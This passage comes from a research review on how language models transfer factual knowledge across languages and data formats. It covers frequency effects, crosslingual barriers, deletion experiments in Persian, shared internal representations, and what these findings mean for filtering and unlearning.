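How often a fact appeared in the training documents explained most of the results. Late in training, the chance that the model recalled a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the number of documents containing it, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The model's English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion of the 1.7 trillion training tokens and barely improved after that.

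The model also recalled some rare facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it failed to recall. Below that count, they found 7 recalled facts in English, 134 in French, 238 in Korean and 384 in Catalan. They attribute most of the non-English cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. Many concerned a country's continent or a person's religion. Languages in other scripts also gained facts about manufacturers and musical instruments, and Latin-script languages gained a wider range, including citizenship. The model's internal states were closer to their English counterparts for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

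This supports transfer but doesn't prove it. There are only a few continents and major religions, so some of the correct answers may be guesses. "Rare" is also a loose label, since the cut-off for Arabic was 3,485 documents and 209 of the model's 210 correct Arabic answers fell below it. Most facts in non-Latin scripts did appear very few times or never, but it's impossible to tell from the label which of the 209 the model had hardly seen in Arabic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that showing cause and effect would require changing the training data.

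If their account is right, filtering English text would also keep a model from recalling many facts in other languages whose text rarely mentions them, because the model learns those facts through English. Filtering would have much less effect on facts that appear often in a language's own text.

### Missing knowledge or less consistent answers?

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, describe a *crosslingual knowledge barrier*, meaning that models struggle to use a fact when asked about it in a language other than the one they learned it in. The researchers translated the questions and answer options of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into a random mix of English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%, although it could translate these languages into English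 about as well as Google Translate.

Part of that drop has little to do with knowledge, because models seem to avoid whichever option looks out of place. Accuracy fell most when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and it was higher than on the all-English exam when only a wrong option was.

Their experiment with TOFU's invented authors is cleaner. After fine-tuning on the English question-answer pairs, models answered best in English and worse in the other four languages. (The scoring compared each response with the English answer, word by word, because the models often replied in English whatever the language of the question.)

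Chua and colleagues lowered the barrier by training models on Wikipedia text in which they had translated each sentence into a randomly chosen language. With five worked examples in the prompt, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the mixed-language exam from 51.0% to 54.5%, while training on the same text in English left it at 50.4%. Training on a smaller collection translated in the same way improved models' answers to a Harry Potter quiz, even in languages not used in the translations. A keyword search had found no Harry Potter characters or spells in that collection, so the training probably made existing knowledge easier to recall. Ordinary multilingual training after unlearning might likewise bring back facts in languages where the model had seemed to lose them, but Chua and colleagues did not test this.

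Piratla and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that a model usually favours the same answer in both languages but gives it less consistently in the target language. In their account, the model assigns each possible answer a score, and the list of scores *z* is the same in both languages. A number α sets how strongly the model prefers the top answer:

$$p_{\text{source}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_s z),\qquad p_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_t z),\qquad \alpha_t\le\alpha_s.$$

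The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and a smaller α makes those probabilities more even. Suppose a model learned Tandove's birthplace in English and, when asked in English, answers "Aveiro" 80% of the time, "Porto" 10% and "Lisbon" 10%. If α is half as large in Spanish, the probabilities there are about 59%, 21% and 21%. A single Spanish answer is then wrong about two times in five, but the most common of many answers will almost certainly be "Aveiro". If there were a real barrier, a different city would have the highest score in Spanish, and the most common answer would be wrong even after many repeated questions.

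Piratla and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question in each language. As they combined more answers, the results in the source and target languages became more similar. They estimate that the two eventually agree on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the mixed-language exam. The languages also agreed more often on questions that the model answered consistently in the source language, as the account predicts. They also showed models each question together with translations into five other languages, none written in the source language's script. This raised GPT-5's overall ECLeKTic score from 50.9% to 54.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7% to 35.7%.

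The 90% figure is less decisive than it looks because it is a share of all questions, including those that a model gets right in both languages or wrong in both. The models' average accuracy was only 4 to 13 points lower in the target languages than in the source language, so the remaining 10% of questions could account for much of the gap. For most questions, the estimate also relies on vectors that represent the meaning of each answer, and wrong answers that name two different cities might have similar vectors. Questions whose answer is a year give better evidence because a program can check the answers exactly. On these questions, after ten answers, three of the four models showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between source and target languages.

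Names cause much of the drop in accuracy when a question is translated. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names in their source-language form, two Gemini 2.0 models regained 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy.

If barriers between languages are real, a leftover Spanish copy mainly helps people who ask in Spanish, and a developer has to deal with each language more or less separately to remove a fact. If the problem is inconsistency, a copy in any language leaves the fact available in all of them to anyone who asks often enough or uses the original spelling of a name. Unlearning that erased the common scores would then work in every language, but a developer could not confirm this from a few wrong answers in Spanish. For large models and widely used languages, the results with years, hints and translations fit inconsistency better. Small models transfer so little that a real barrier remains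 plausible, and Piratla and colleagues caution that their analysis may not apply to languages with little training data.

### When the fact is in a document

Many chatbots also look up documents before answering, so they can state a fact that their weights no longer contain. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied *query-language preference*, the tendency to rely on documents in the language of the question. The researchers gave eight models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali together with the English article on the same topic. They used only facts more recent than a model's training data and dropped questions that the model could answer without the articles.

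When only the non-English article contained the fact, the five closed models, including GPT-5.5, found it about equally well whether the question was in English or in the article's language. The three small open models scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English. When Ki and colleagues edited the English article to give a conflicting answer, the eight models gave the original fact an average of 55.7 points more often if the question was in the language of the non-English article. Swapping the two versions reversed the effect.

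These tests measure how a model uses documents it is given, so they don't show which of two conflicting facts in its weights a model would state. They do show the limits of cleaning up only the English documents that a chatbot can search. If those documents omit Tandove's birthplace, a strong model can find it on a Spanish page and answer in English. If they give a false birthplace, English speakers will mostly get the false one and Spanish speakers the real one.

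## What happens when a fact is deleted from one language's training text?

Tests on finished models don't show whether a correct answer came from another language or from an overlooked copy of the fact in the same language. To avoid this problem, Romina Oji and colleagues at Linköping University trained a small English model further on Persian text from which they had deleted 500 facts, then asked it for those facts in Persian (*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, 2026).

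Such a model might correctly complete a Persian sentence about where Albert Einstein died for any of three reasons. It may have learned the fact in English and carried it over to Persian (transfer), learned it directly from Persian text, or used *shallow cues*, such as picking an Iranian city for anyone with a Persian name. Oji and colleagues wanted to measure transfer, so they tried to prevent the other two.

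### How the experiment worked

The 500 facts form the SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer) dataset, which has 25 fact triples for each of 20 relations, such as capital, occupation and place of death. General facts about globally known subjects account for 386 of them, and the other 114 concern subjects rooted in Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. A native Persian speaker checked every triple. The researchers avoided very common subjects because sentences about subjects such as Iran and Microsoft made up about 6% of the Persian text, and deleting them would have distorted the language itself.

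The model has 572 million parameters. It had trained on about 187 billion tokens of English before the researchers gave it about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in so that it wouldn't forget what it knew. They trained a separate copy on each of five versions of the Persian text. One was the full corpus, and the others were:

- *Co-occurrence removal:* they deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact, in any listed spelling. This removed 0.6% of the text.
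- *Full subject removal:* they deleted every sentence that named the subject, whatever else it contained. This removed 8.5%.
- *Template replacement:* they replaced the sentences naming the subject with neutral ones that contained the name but gave no hint of the fact.
- *Random removal:* they deleted 7.8% of the text at random but kept every sentence that named any of the subjects or objects. This is a control. If accuracy fell here too, the cause would be the smaller amount of text and not the missing facts.

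The researchers gave the model five possible answers and made the four wrong ones hard to rule out using shallow cues. For a capital, the wrong answers included the country's largest other cities and the capitals of its neighbours. For an Iranian's birthplace, they were other major Iranian cities. In an easier version, the researchers drew the wrong answers at random from the other answers for the same relation, so a Persian name might appear with one Iranian city and four foreign ones. In both versions, the model's choice was the answer that made the completed sentence most probable, averaged over five wordings.

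| Persian training text | Persian accuracy, hard wrong answers | Persian accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random removal | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Co-occurrence removal | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Full subject removal | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Template replacement | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| None (English model) | 26.0% | 31.4% |

Random removal made almost no difference, so the losses in the other conditions come from which sentences were deleted, not from having less Persian training text.

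### About a third of the recall remained

Guessing among five answers would give 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% on the hard version without any Persian training, so Oji and colleagues treat 26.0% as the floor. The share of recall that survived full subject removal is then

$$\frac{32.4-26.0}{46.6-26.0}=\frac{6.4}{20.6}\approx 31\%.$$

The model trained on the full corpus gave 103 more correct answers than the floor, and 32 of those (31%) remained after the researchers deleted every Persian sentence about the subjects. The share is similar with random wrong answers (36%) and when the prompts are questions instead of statements (32%). The 31% figure is rough because, with only 500 facts, the 6.4-point gap is only a little over twice its standard error if the two models' answers are treated as independent.

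The floor is also uncertain. Nobody trained the ideal comparison, a model that can read both English and Persian but has never read the facts in either language, similar to the retain-only reference model in unlearning. The English model is an imperfect substitute because it can't read Persian, so it can't use cues in Persian sentences. If the right floor is above 26.0%, less than a third of the recall came from transfer.

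However, full subject removal may hide some transfer, because it deletes every Persian spelling of the subject's name along with the facts. A model that knows where "Einstein" died may fail in Persian only because it doesn't connect the Persian spelling with the English one. Template replacement tests this by keeping the name in neutral sentences. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, perhaps because the repetitive sentences taught the model a shallow, Persian-only picture of each subject. But when prompts were written as questions, accuracy was higher with template replacement (31.1%) than with full subject removal (28.2%), so it is unclear whether knowing the name helps.

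Another comparison also suggests that English text is an important source of these facts. A model of the same size trained on the full Persian corpus and no English scored 35.0%, only 2.6 points above the model trained on English but on no Persian sentences about the subjects. The Persian-only model had much less training overall, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two sources.

### Why deleting sentences with both names was not enough

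After co-occurrence removal, 14.0 of the 20.6 points remained, or about two-thirds. Some of that could be transfer from English. But of the facts it got wrong in English, the model answered 30.1% correctly in Persian. It is unlikely to have transferred those from English, which suggests another source. After full subject removal, that share was 24.4%, almost the same as the English model's 24.1%.

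Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned facts from text that spread them across several sentences. For example, in "Einstein moved to the United States in 1933. He died in Princeton," neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton", so co-occurrence removal keeps the whole passage. Full subject removal deletes the first sentence but leaves "He died in Princeton." The researchers also split sentences longer than 300 characters before searching, which could have separated a subject from its object.

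Nadkarni and colleagues saw a similar pattern within English. A developer who deletes every mention of a subject loses a lot of training text. In the Persian experiment, it meant deleting about 14 times as much text for the same 500 facts, including all the other information about the subjects in those sentences.

### Transfer depends on what the model knows in English

If the surviving answers come from English, the model should do better in Persian on facts it knows in English. After full subject removal, it answered 258 of the 500 facts correctly in English. In Persian, it got 39.9% of those right and 24.4% of the facts it had missed in English. For the English model without Persian training, the two figures were 27.5% and 24.1%.

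Oji and colleagues take this as evidence of limited transfer, because if the 258 facts were just easier, the English model should have done better on them too. But the English model could have missed even easy facts, because a model has to read some Persian before it can guess answers in Persian, such as which of six continents a country is on. The 15.5-point difference therefore probably reflects both transfer and easier questions. Even so, 155 of the 258 facts that the model got right in English were wrong in Persian.

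The results also varied by relation. Accuracy at identifying a capital city's country fell from 96% with the full corpus to 48% after full subject removal, and accuracy on continents fell from 92% to 52%. Accuracy on place of death was very low in every condition and in both languages. The model never learned those facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether that kind of biographical detail transfers.

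### Rare subjects hardly transfer

How often a subject appeared in the English text made a large difference. The figures below cover facts that the model answered correctly in English, after full subject removal in Persian:

| Mentions of the subject in English | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Near the floor |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 46% to 51% |

Frequent mentions in English were not enough for reliable recall. For subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, the model trained on the full Persian corpus scored 82%, and the model trained after full subject removal scored 51%.

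Frequency also explains most of the difference between general and Persian-related facts. After full subject removal, the model answered 41.5% of the general facts it had got right in English correctly in Persian, compared with 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The two groups of subjects appear about equally often in the Persian text, with medians of 35,000 and 40,000 mentions, but in the English text the median is 196,000 for general subjects and 284 for Persian-related ones.

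That 25.0% is only 6 of the 24 Persian-related facts that the model got right in English. It was tested on 114 such facts and would have got about 24 right by guessing, so it seems to have had almost no English knowledge of these subjects to transfer. When the wrong answers were random, Persian-related facts scored higher instead (55.2% against 48.7%), because a Persian name is a strong hint when most of the other options are foreign. Using only this easier test would have made local knowledge appear to transfer especially well.

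Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, also found that the facts that transferred between languages tended to appear in more documents. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, then on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian, and asked it about the culture of each language's speakers. Facts that transferred from English appeared in an average of 9.0 of the English documents the researchers checked for each fact, compared with 4.2 for all the facts. Facts that transferred into English appeared in an average of 4.7 of the documents checked in the other language, compared with 2.2 for all the facts.

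### How far the Persian result applies

The experiment covers only English and Persian, which have different scripts and almost no shared vocabulary, so facts probably transferred less easily than they would between English and Spanish. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on artificial languages and found that facts transferred less when the languages were easy to tell apart, as English and Persian are.

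The model is also small. Larger models did much better on ECLeKTic, though part of their advantage may come from training on the facts in more languages. Nobody has repeated the deletion experiment at a larger scale.

For data filtering, it matters more which language the facts are deleted from. Oji and colleagues deleted facts from Persian text and kept them in English. A developer who uses an English filter, such as that of O'Brien and colleagues, does the opposite, since many of the facts deleted from English remain in other languages.

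### Deleting English and keeping the rest

No published experiment appears to have deleted real facts from a model's English training text, kept them in another language and then tested the model in English. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that facts move into English fairly easily. *LiveCLKTBench* trained existing models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on documents in one language about films, songs and matches too recent for the models to have already read about in English, then asked about them in other languages. Transfer from Japanese to English was often better than from English to Japanese. Zhang, Liao and Feng likewise found transfer into English from all four languages they studied, but little from English into Tibetan or Mongolian. However, they left the English facts in place and measured transfer by how much it helped to put translated sentences side by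 side in the training text.

Research on leaked test questions provides further evidence. If a model trains on a Spanish translation of an exam, its score on the English original may rise. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tried this with the MMLU exam in seven languages. Training Llama 3 8B on the English questions and answers raised its score from 63.8% to 98.0%, and training on the Spanish translation raised it to 80.6%. Spanish therefore gave 49% of the gain from English. The same calculation for the other languages gives:

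| Language of the leaked exam | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 49% | 46% |
| Italian | 47% | 39% |
| French | 45% | 42% |
| German | 4% | 35% |
| Chinese | 21% | 21% |
| Korean | 13% | 5% |
| Japanese | 7% | 6% |

Apart from German in one model, the European languages helped far more than the Asian ones. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) found that Arabic translations raised the English scores of four other models by 3 to 11 points. Two common methods for detecting memorised English test questions mostly missed the effect. A developer who used such methods to check a filtered model could miss knowledge the model had learned from Arabic.

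The models in these experiments had already been trained on a great deal of English text about the exam's subjects, much of which a filter would remove. A translated question may only have strengthened an answer they had partly learned. Abbas and colleagues also gave their comparison models no extra Arabic questions on other topics, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

The closest controlled test is much less favourable to transfer. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues trained models from scratch on equal amounts of two languages. They added 2,048 invented facts (such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles") in groups that appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. Some facts therefore appeared often in Arabic and never in English. The researchers then estimated how much each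 appearance in either language raised accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy in English}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{en}}N_{\text{en}}+\beta_{\text{ar}}N_{\text{ar}}+\text{error}.$$

Here *N* is the number of times a fact appeared in a language, and the ratio β<sub>ar</sub>/β<sub>en</sub> is the value of an Arabic appearance relative to an English one. They repeated the calculation for accuracy in Arabic and averaged the two directions. The average was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, the smaller model's average was 1.9%. Taken literally, the English–Arabic averages mean that 1,000 appearances in the other language would raise accuracy as much as 9 in the tested language for the small model and 59 for the large one. These estimates are less precise than they look, because accuracy rises quickly with the first few appearances and then levels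 off, so a straight line fits it poorly.

These values are much smaller than the high scores on *LiveCLKTBench* partly because the two studies measure transfer differently. *LiveCLKTBench* questions have four answer options, so lucky guesses count as transfer, while Gaber and colleagues compare gains from each language, which largely cancels out guessing. The models in *LiveCLKTBench* had also finished their multilingual training before they were exposed to the new facts, and may already have had good links between their languages.

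The Persian result may not hold for transfer into English, because that model learned English first and Persian later, whereas developers often mix languages throughout training. An English filter would also remove most mentions of some subjects but few mentions of others. For the general subjects in SIFT, it would remove a median of 196,000 English mentions and leave 35,000 in Persian. For the Persian-related subjects, it would remove 284 and leave 40,000. If transfer into English depends on frequency as transfer into Persian did, the filter would be least effective at removing facts about the people and places mentioned most in other languages.

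## When does a model keep one shared record of a fact for several languages?

A model that learns Mirela Tandove's birthplace from a Spanish sentence can give it in English only if it connects the two languages. It may keep a *shared record*, meaning that the same weights supply "Aveiro" whatever the language of the question, or it may keep separate records and learn or lose the fact in each language independently. Researchers have studied this by examining the internal states of trained models and by training tiny models on facts they control.

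### From the question to the answer

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the token's *state*, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies this conversion after an earlier layer, such as layer 20, which gives a rough idea of the model's prediction at that point.

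In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English. They gave the models a prompt containing four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent was likely. Around the middle, "flower" became likely, although the prompt contained no English. The correct answer, 花, overtook it only near the end. The pattern was the same in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when they had to fill in a missing word.

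Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work in a "concept space" that isn't tied to one language but lies closer to English than to the others. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English before processing it.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, traced the same process for facts. They asked Llama-2-7B questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" in 12 languages and measured how similar its states were for pairs of questions in different languages. Some pairs asked for the same fact, some asked for the same relation with a different subject, and some had nothing in common. The layers at which these pairs diverge show what the model is working out:

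| Layer (of 32) | What happens to the states |
|---|---|
| Around 9 | Questions about different relations diverge, so the state now reflects the relation |
| From 12 | Questions with the same relation but different answers diverge, so the state reflects the answer |
| 12 to 28 | The same question in two languages keeps a high similarity, which peaks near 0.8 out of 1 |
| From 28 | The two languages diverge as the model produces a word in the language of the question |

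On this account, a Russian question about Tandove would first activate "birthplace", then the city, and only at the end the Russian spelling, Авейру.

### What happens when researchers change the states

Similar states don't prove that the model uses them in the same way. *Activation patching* is a stronger test. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a state from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

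In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B translate "book" from German into Italian and "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the final token's state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it before about layer 12, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and after that "book" in Italian. The output language and the concept therefore enter the state at different layers, and one can change without the other.

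They also took the states for one concept from prompts in several languages, averaged them and inserted the average. The model translated better with the average than without it, which suggests that the languages share one version of the concept, because averaging separate versions should have produced a useless mixture. They report similar results for six other models, including Llama 2 70B.

Patching also works on factual questions. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied the final state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. For example, the English prompt might be "France's capital is" and the other prompt the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". At some layers, the patched model tended to give Germany's capital in English. The copied state carried the request for a capital and the choice of English,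 and the model applied both to the country in the Spanish prompt.

Fierro and colleagues also patched the model's state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". At somewhat earlier layers, two of the three models often gave France's capital in Spanish, so by then the state contained the relation but not yet the language. In the third model, mT5, which has a different design, both arrived at about the same time. They conclude that subjects and relations are largely independent of language but the final step of extracting the answer is not. They studied only facts that the models answered correctly, so this may not apply to facts that a model knows in just one language.

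Other experiments change *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract with a separate network and can often interpret. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" makes the model give the opposite of "hot" in English, French or Chinese, even though the new features come from an English prompt. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features also works in all three languages, but only when the "synonym" features are set to about six times their normal strength.

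### Whether the shared part is English

The middle layers might look shared only because English dominates the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English. Then they scored each feature by how evenly it was active across languages, from 0 (one language only) to 1 (equally active in all).

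In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the end. The model trained without English followed the same curve, so languages can share the middle layers without English. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, the answer in the second language became much more likely. Getting the exact word usually took further adjustments.

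English still has a special role in models trained mostly on English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that directions computed from English text steered a model's output more effectively than directions computed from the language the model was reading and writing. In BLOOM, whose training data is only 31.3% English, Wang and colleagues found a mixture of mostly Latin-script languages in the middle layers.

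### The right answer can disappear before the end

In one example, Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2 a question in Chinese about Canada's capital. "Ottawa" appeared in its middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto".

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. The model answered correctly 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer was the model's top candidate in the middle layers, but the model failed to translate it correctly. In the other 78.3% of errors, the correct English answer never became the top candidate there.

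Lu and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the model's states when translating a word and when recalling a fact. When they added this one vector during recall, the model converted 67.7% of its English answers correctly, up from 39.6%. A second vector, taken from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the earlier recall step. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. The vectors contained no individual facts, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. After unlearning, a wrong answer in Japanese might likewise mean only that the model can no longer find the fact or put it into Japanese.

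### Similar states without a shared record

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, found that a model's consistent answers in two languages don't necessarily come from a shared representation, particularly if the languages use different scripts. The model may have learned the fact separately in each language.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, taught a one-layer model to add the numbers 0 to 112 in two invented languages with no words in common. Sums wrapped round to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. The model used almost the same small part of its internal space for answers in both languages. But within that space, its states for the same number in the two languages were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.015, where 1 means the same direction.

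The reason is that addition alone doesn't determine which words match. If every number in one language stood for its double, all the sums would still be correct, because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). There are 12,656 such relabellings. Training the model to also pick the larger of two numbers left only one possible matching, and the similarity rose to 0.843. Facts about the world may help a model match words in the same way, since a city's country, river and football club narrow down which Russian name corresponds to "Aveiro".

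Removing the part of the space that held one language's answers also destroyed the model's accuracy in the other language. An unlearning method that wipes out a broad region may therefore reduce accuracy in several languages, even if the model has no shared record of any particular fact.

### How shared records form

These studies don't explain why a model shares some facts between languages and separates others. Blum and colleagues studied this by training many small models, most with about 2 million parameters and six layers, on text about invented people. Each person had a city and year of birth and a city and year of death. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates made from random words, and they shared only the names, cities and years.

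Between 0% and 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, and the rest appeared in only one. Blum and colleagues tested the single-language facts in both languages, using new wordings. Every model scored above 99% in the language in which it had learned the fact, but accuracy in the other ranged from 40% to 100%.

They measured sharing with a *language unification score*:

$$\text{unification}=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right].$$

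Here *X* is the set of the model's representations of a fact's different wordings in one language, and *Y* is the set for the same fact in the other language. The function sim is the average cosine similarity between two sets, and 𝔼 is the average over facts that appear in both languages. Suppose the English wordings of Tandove's birthplace have an average similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.45 with the Spanish ones. The score for that fact is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. A score near 1 means that changing the language changes the representations about as much as rewording the fact within one language.

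An untrained model also scores about 1, because it hasn't yet learned to tell the languages apart. Blum and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by accuracy in the training language when they used it to choose the best version of a model.

Across training runs, the score had a correlation with accuracy in the other language of 0.97 when it was computed from activations (the internal states just before the city or year) and 0.94 when it was computed from gradients. The gradient result bears more directly on unlearning, because similar gradients mean that training on a fact in either language changes much the same weights. However, models that saw more facts in both languages had both higher scores and higher accuracy, which may account for part of the correlation.

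In a model that later transferred poorly between languages, the representations went through an early phase of grouping by language instead of by fact. Blum and colleagues trace this to two properties of the data.

**The language predicts the content.** Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that hasn't yet learned where anyone was born can use the language to make better guesses. The researchers tested this by adding the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. One made each city and year equally common in both languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences. Accuracy in the other language was consistently worst with the exaggerated differences. Evening out the differences improved accuracy even when no fact appeared in both languages.

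**Transfer was worse when the language was easy to recognise.** In the basic experiment, each template word belonged to only one language, so any one of them identified it. When Blum and colleagues made this harder by having the model read one character at a time, transfer improved. It got worse when they then put one language's templates in capitals and the other's in lower case, although the sentences were otherwise unchanged. Using more templates helped when no single word identified the language, but using ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

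A single model can keep a shared record of some facts and separate records of others for each language. One of the models had perfect accuracy in the other language on birth and death years but not on cities, although its accuracy on cities was perfect in the training language. This is possibly because the data had 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years. Each year therefore appeared more often and was probably spread more evenly across the two languages, which would make the language a weaker clue to the year. If real models behave similarly, unlearning Tandove's details in English might also remove her birth year in Spanish but leave her birthplace in Spanish intact.

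### How far the results from tiny models extend

Blum and colleagues repeated their experiments with models a tenth and ten times the size, and found little difference. But even the largest had only about 20 million parameters, and the four-layer model that Harrasse and colleagues trained lacked the rise and fall in sharing that appeared in deeper ones. The invented languages also made sharing easier because names and cities had the same spelling in both, as "Aveiro" does in English and Spanish but not in English and Russian.

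Blum and colleagues found that four recent open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters tended to answer factual questions more consistently between English and another language when the two languages shared more tokens. The average correlation was 0.69. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because languages that share many tokens with English often have other things in common with it.

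The best test at a larger scale comes from *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. Besides real languages, Gaber and colleagues used two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different ID number in the second copy. Seeing a fact in one copy did not help the model recall it in the other. The estimated benefit, relative to seeing the fact in the tested copy itself, was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, and these small negative values are noise. Names also had different tokens in the two copies, unlike in Blum and colleagues' experiments.

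They then made the copies harder to tell apart by forcing each pair of matching tokens to share part of its *embedding*, the vector that represents a token when it enters the model:

| How the smaller model treated matching tokens | Value of an appearance in the other copy |
|---|---|
| Fully separate | −2.6% |
| 20% of the embedding shared | 8.6% |
| 50% of the embedding shared | 82.7% |
| Identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

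These results are consistent with Blum and colleagues' claim that tokens unique to one language encourage separate records. But shared tokens aren't enough, because the words also have to correspond in meaning, as Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment with numbers suggests. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word in the training text with its English dictionary equivalent, the value of an appearance in the other language rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one. With a shuffled dictionary, which paired the same English words with the wrong Arabic words, the value rose to only 3.0% in the smaller model. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%.

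The tiny models are good evidence about what can make a model keep separate records of a fact for different languages, but they don't show how often large models do this. The strongest models on the ECLeKTic test transferred over three-quarters of the facts they knew, far more than the results for either model in the Arabic experiment would suggest. These stronger models had much more training and probably many more indirect links between languages, such as translations, shared names and texts that mix languages.

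### What this means for removal

A shared record makes filtering harder and unlearning potentially easier. Separate records do the opposite:

| Attempt at removal | Shared record | Separate records |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out the English text and leaving the Spanish | English speakers can still get the fact | English speakers mostly lose the fact, and Spanish speakers keep it |
| Unlearning the fact in English | The fact may disappear in every language | The fact remains in Spanish |

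English and Persian seem closer to the right-hand column, judging by the limited transfer in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. A model's record of a fact can also have a shared part and parts specific to each language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a part of the weights common to all languages erased a fact in all of them, while removing the part specific to one language affected little else.

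Even when languages share one record of a fact, unlearning the fact in English may not remove it in the others. Training could make "Aveiro" less likely by changing only the last layers, where the model turns an answer into English words. The middle layers would still supply the birthplace, so the model could give it when asked in Spanish.

Whether a model shares one record of a fact between languages depends on the pair of languages and the kind of fact, so a developer can't assume that the model handles all languages and facts the same way. If the model learned Tandove's birthplace from English, Spanish and Persian text, unlearning it in English might also remove it in Spanish but leave a separate Persian record intact.

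## Can a model answer in prose about facts it saw only as triples, tables or code?

Suppose a developer deletes every sentence about Mirela Tandove, in every language, from a model's training data, but a table row, a triple and a Python dictionary still give her birthplace. A user who asks "Where was Mirela Tandove born?" will get the answer only if the model can state in prose a fact it learned from one of these formats.

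Researchers have studied transfer from triples, tables and code to prose much less than transfer between languages. The one good experiment on triples dates from 2022, and the evidence on tables and code is indirect. Newer work, nearly all of it on different kinds of English text, helps explain why a model can give a fact in one form but fail to give it in another.

### Triples

In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) further trained T5, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks, on 35.7 million triples from Wikidata. They wrote each triple as a line of text and hid its subject or object. For example, given "Pulp Fiction, award received" and a blank, the model had to supply "Palme d'Or". Half of the training examples were ordinary web text, to keep the model's English from getting worse.

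They trained other copies of T5 on 15.6 million sentences containing the same facts, such as "Quentin Tarantino won the Palme d'Or in 1994 for Pulp Fiction", and others on web text alone. Every model then practised on question-answer pairs from each test before answering new questions from memory. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, gave these shares of exactly correct answers:

| Test | No extra training | More web text | Triples | Sentences |
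|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.0% | 44.1% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| WikiHop | 24.8% | 22.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
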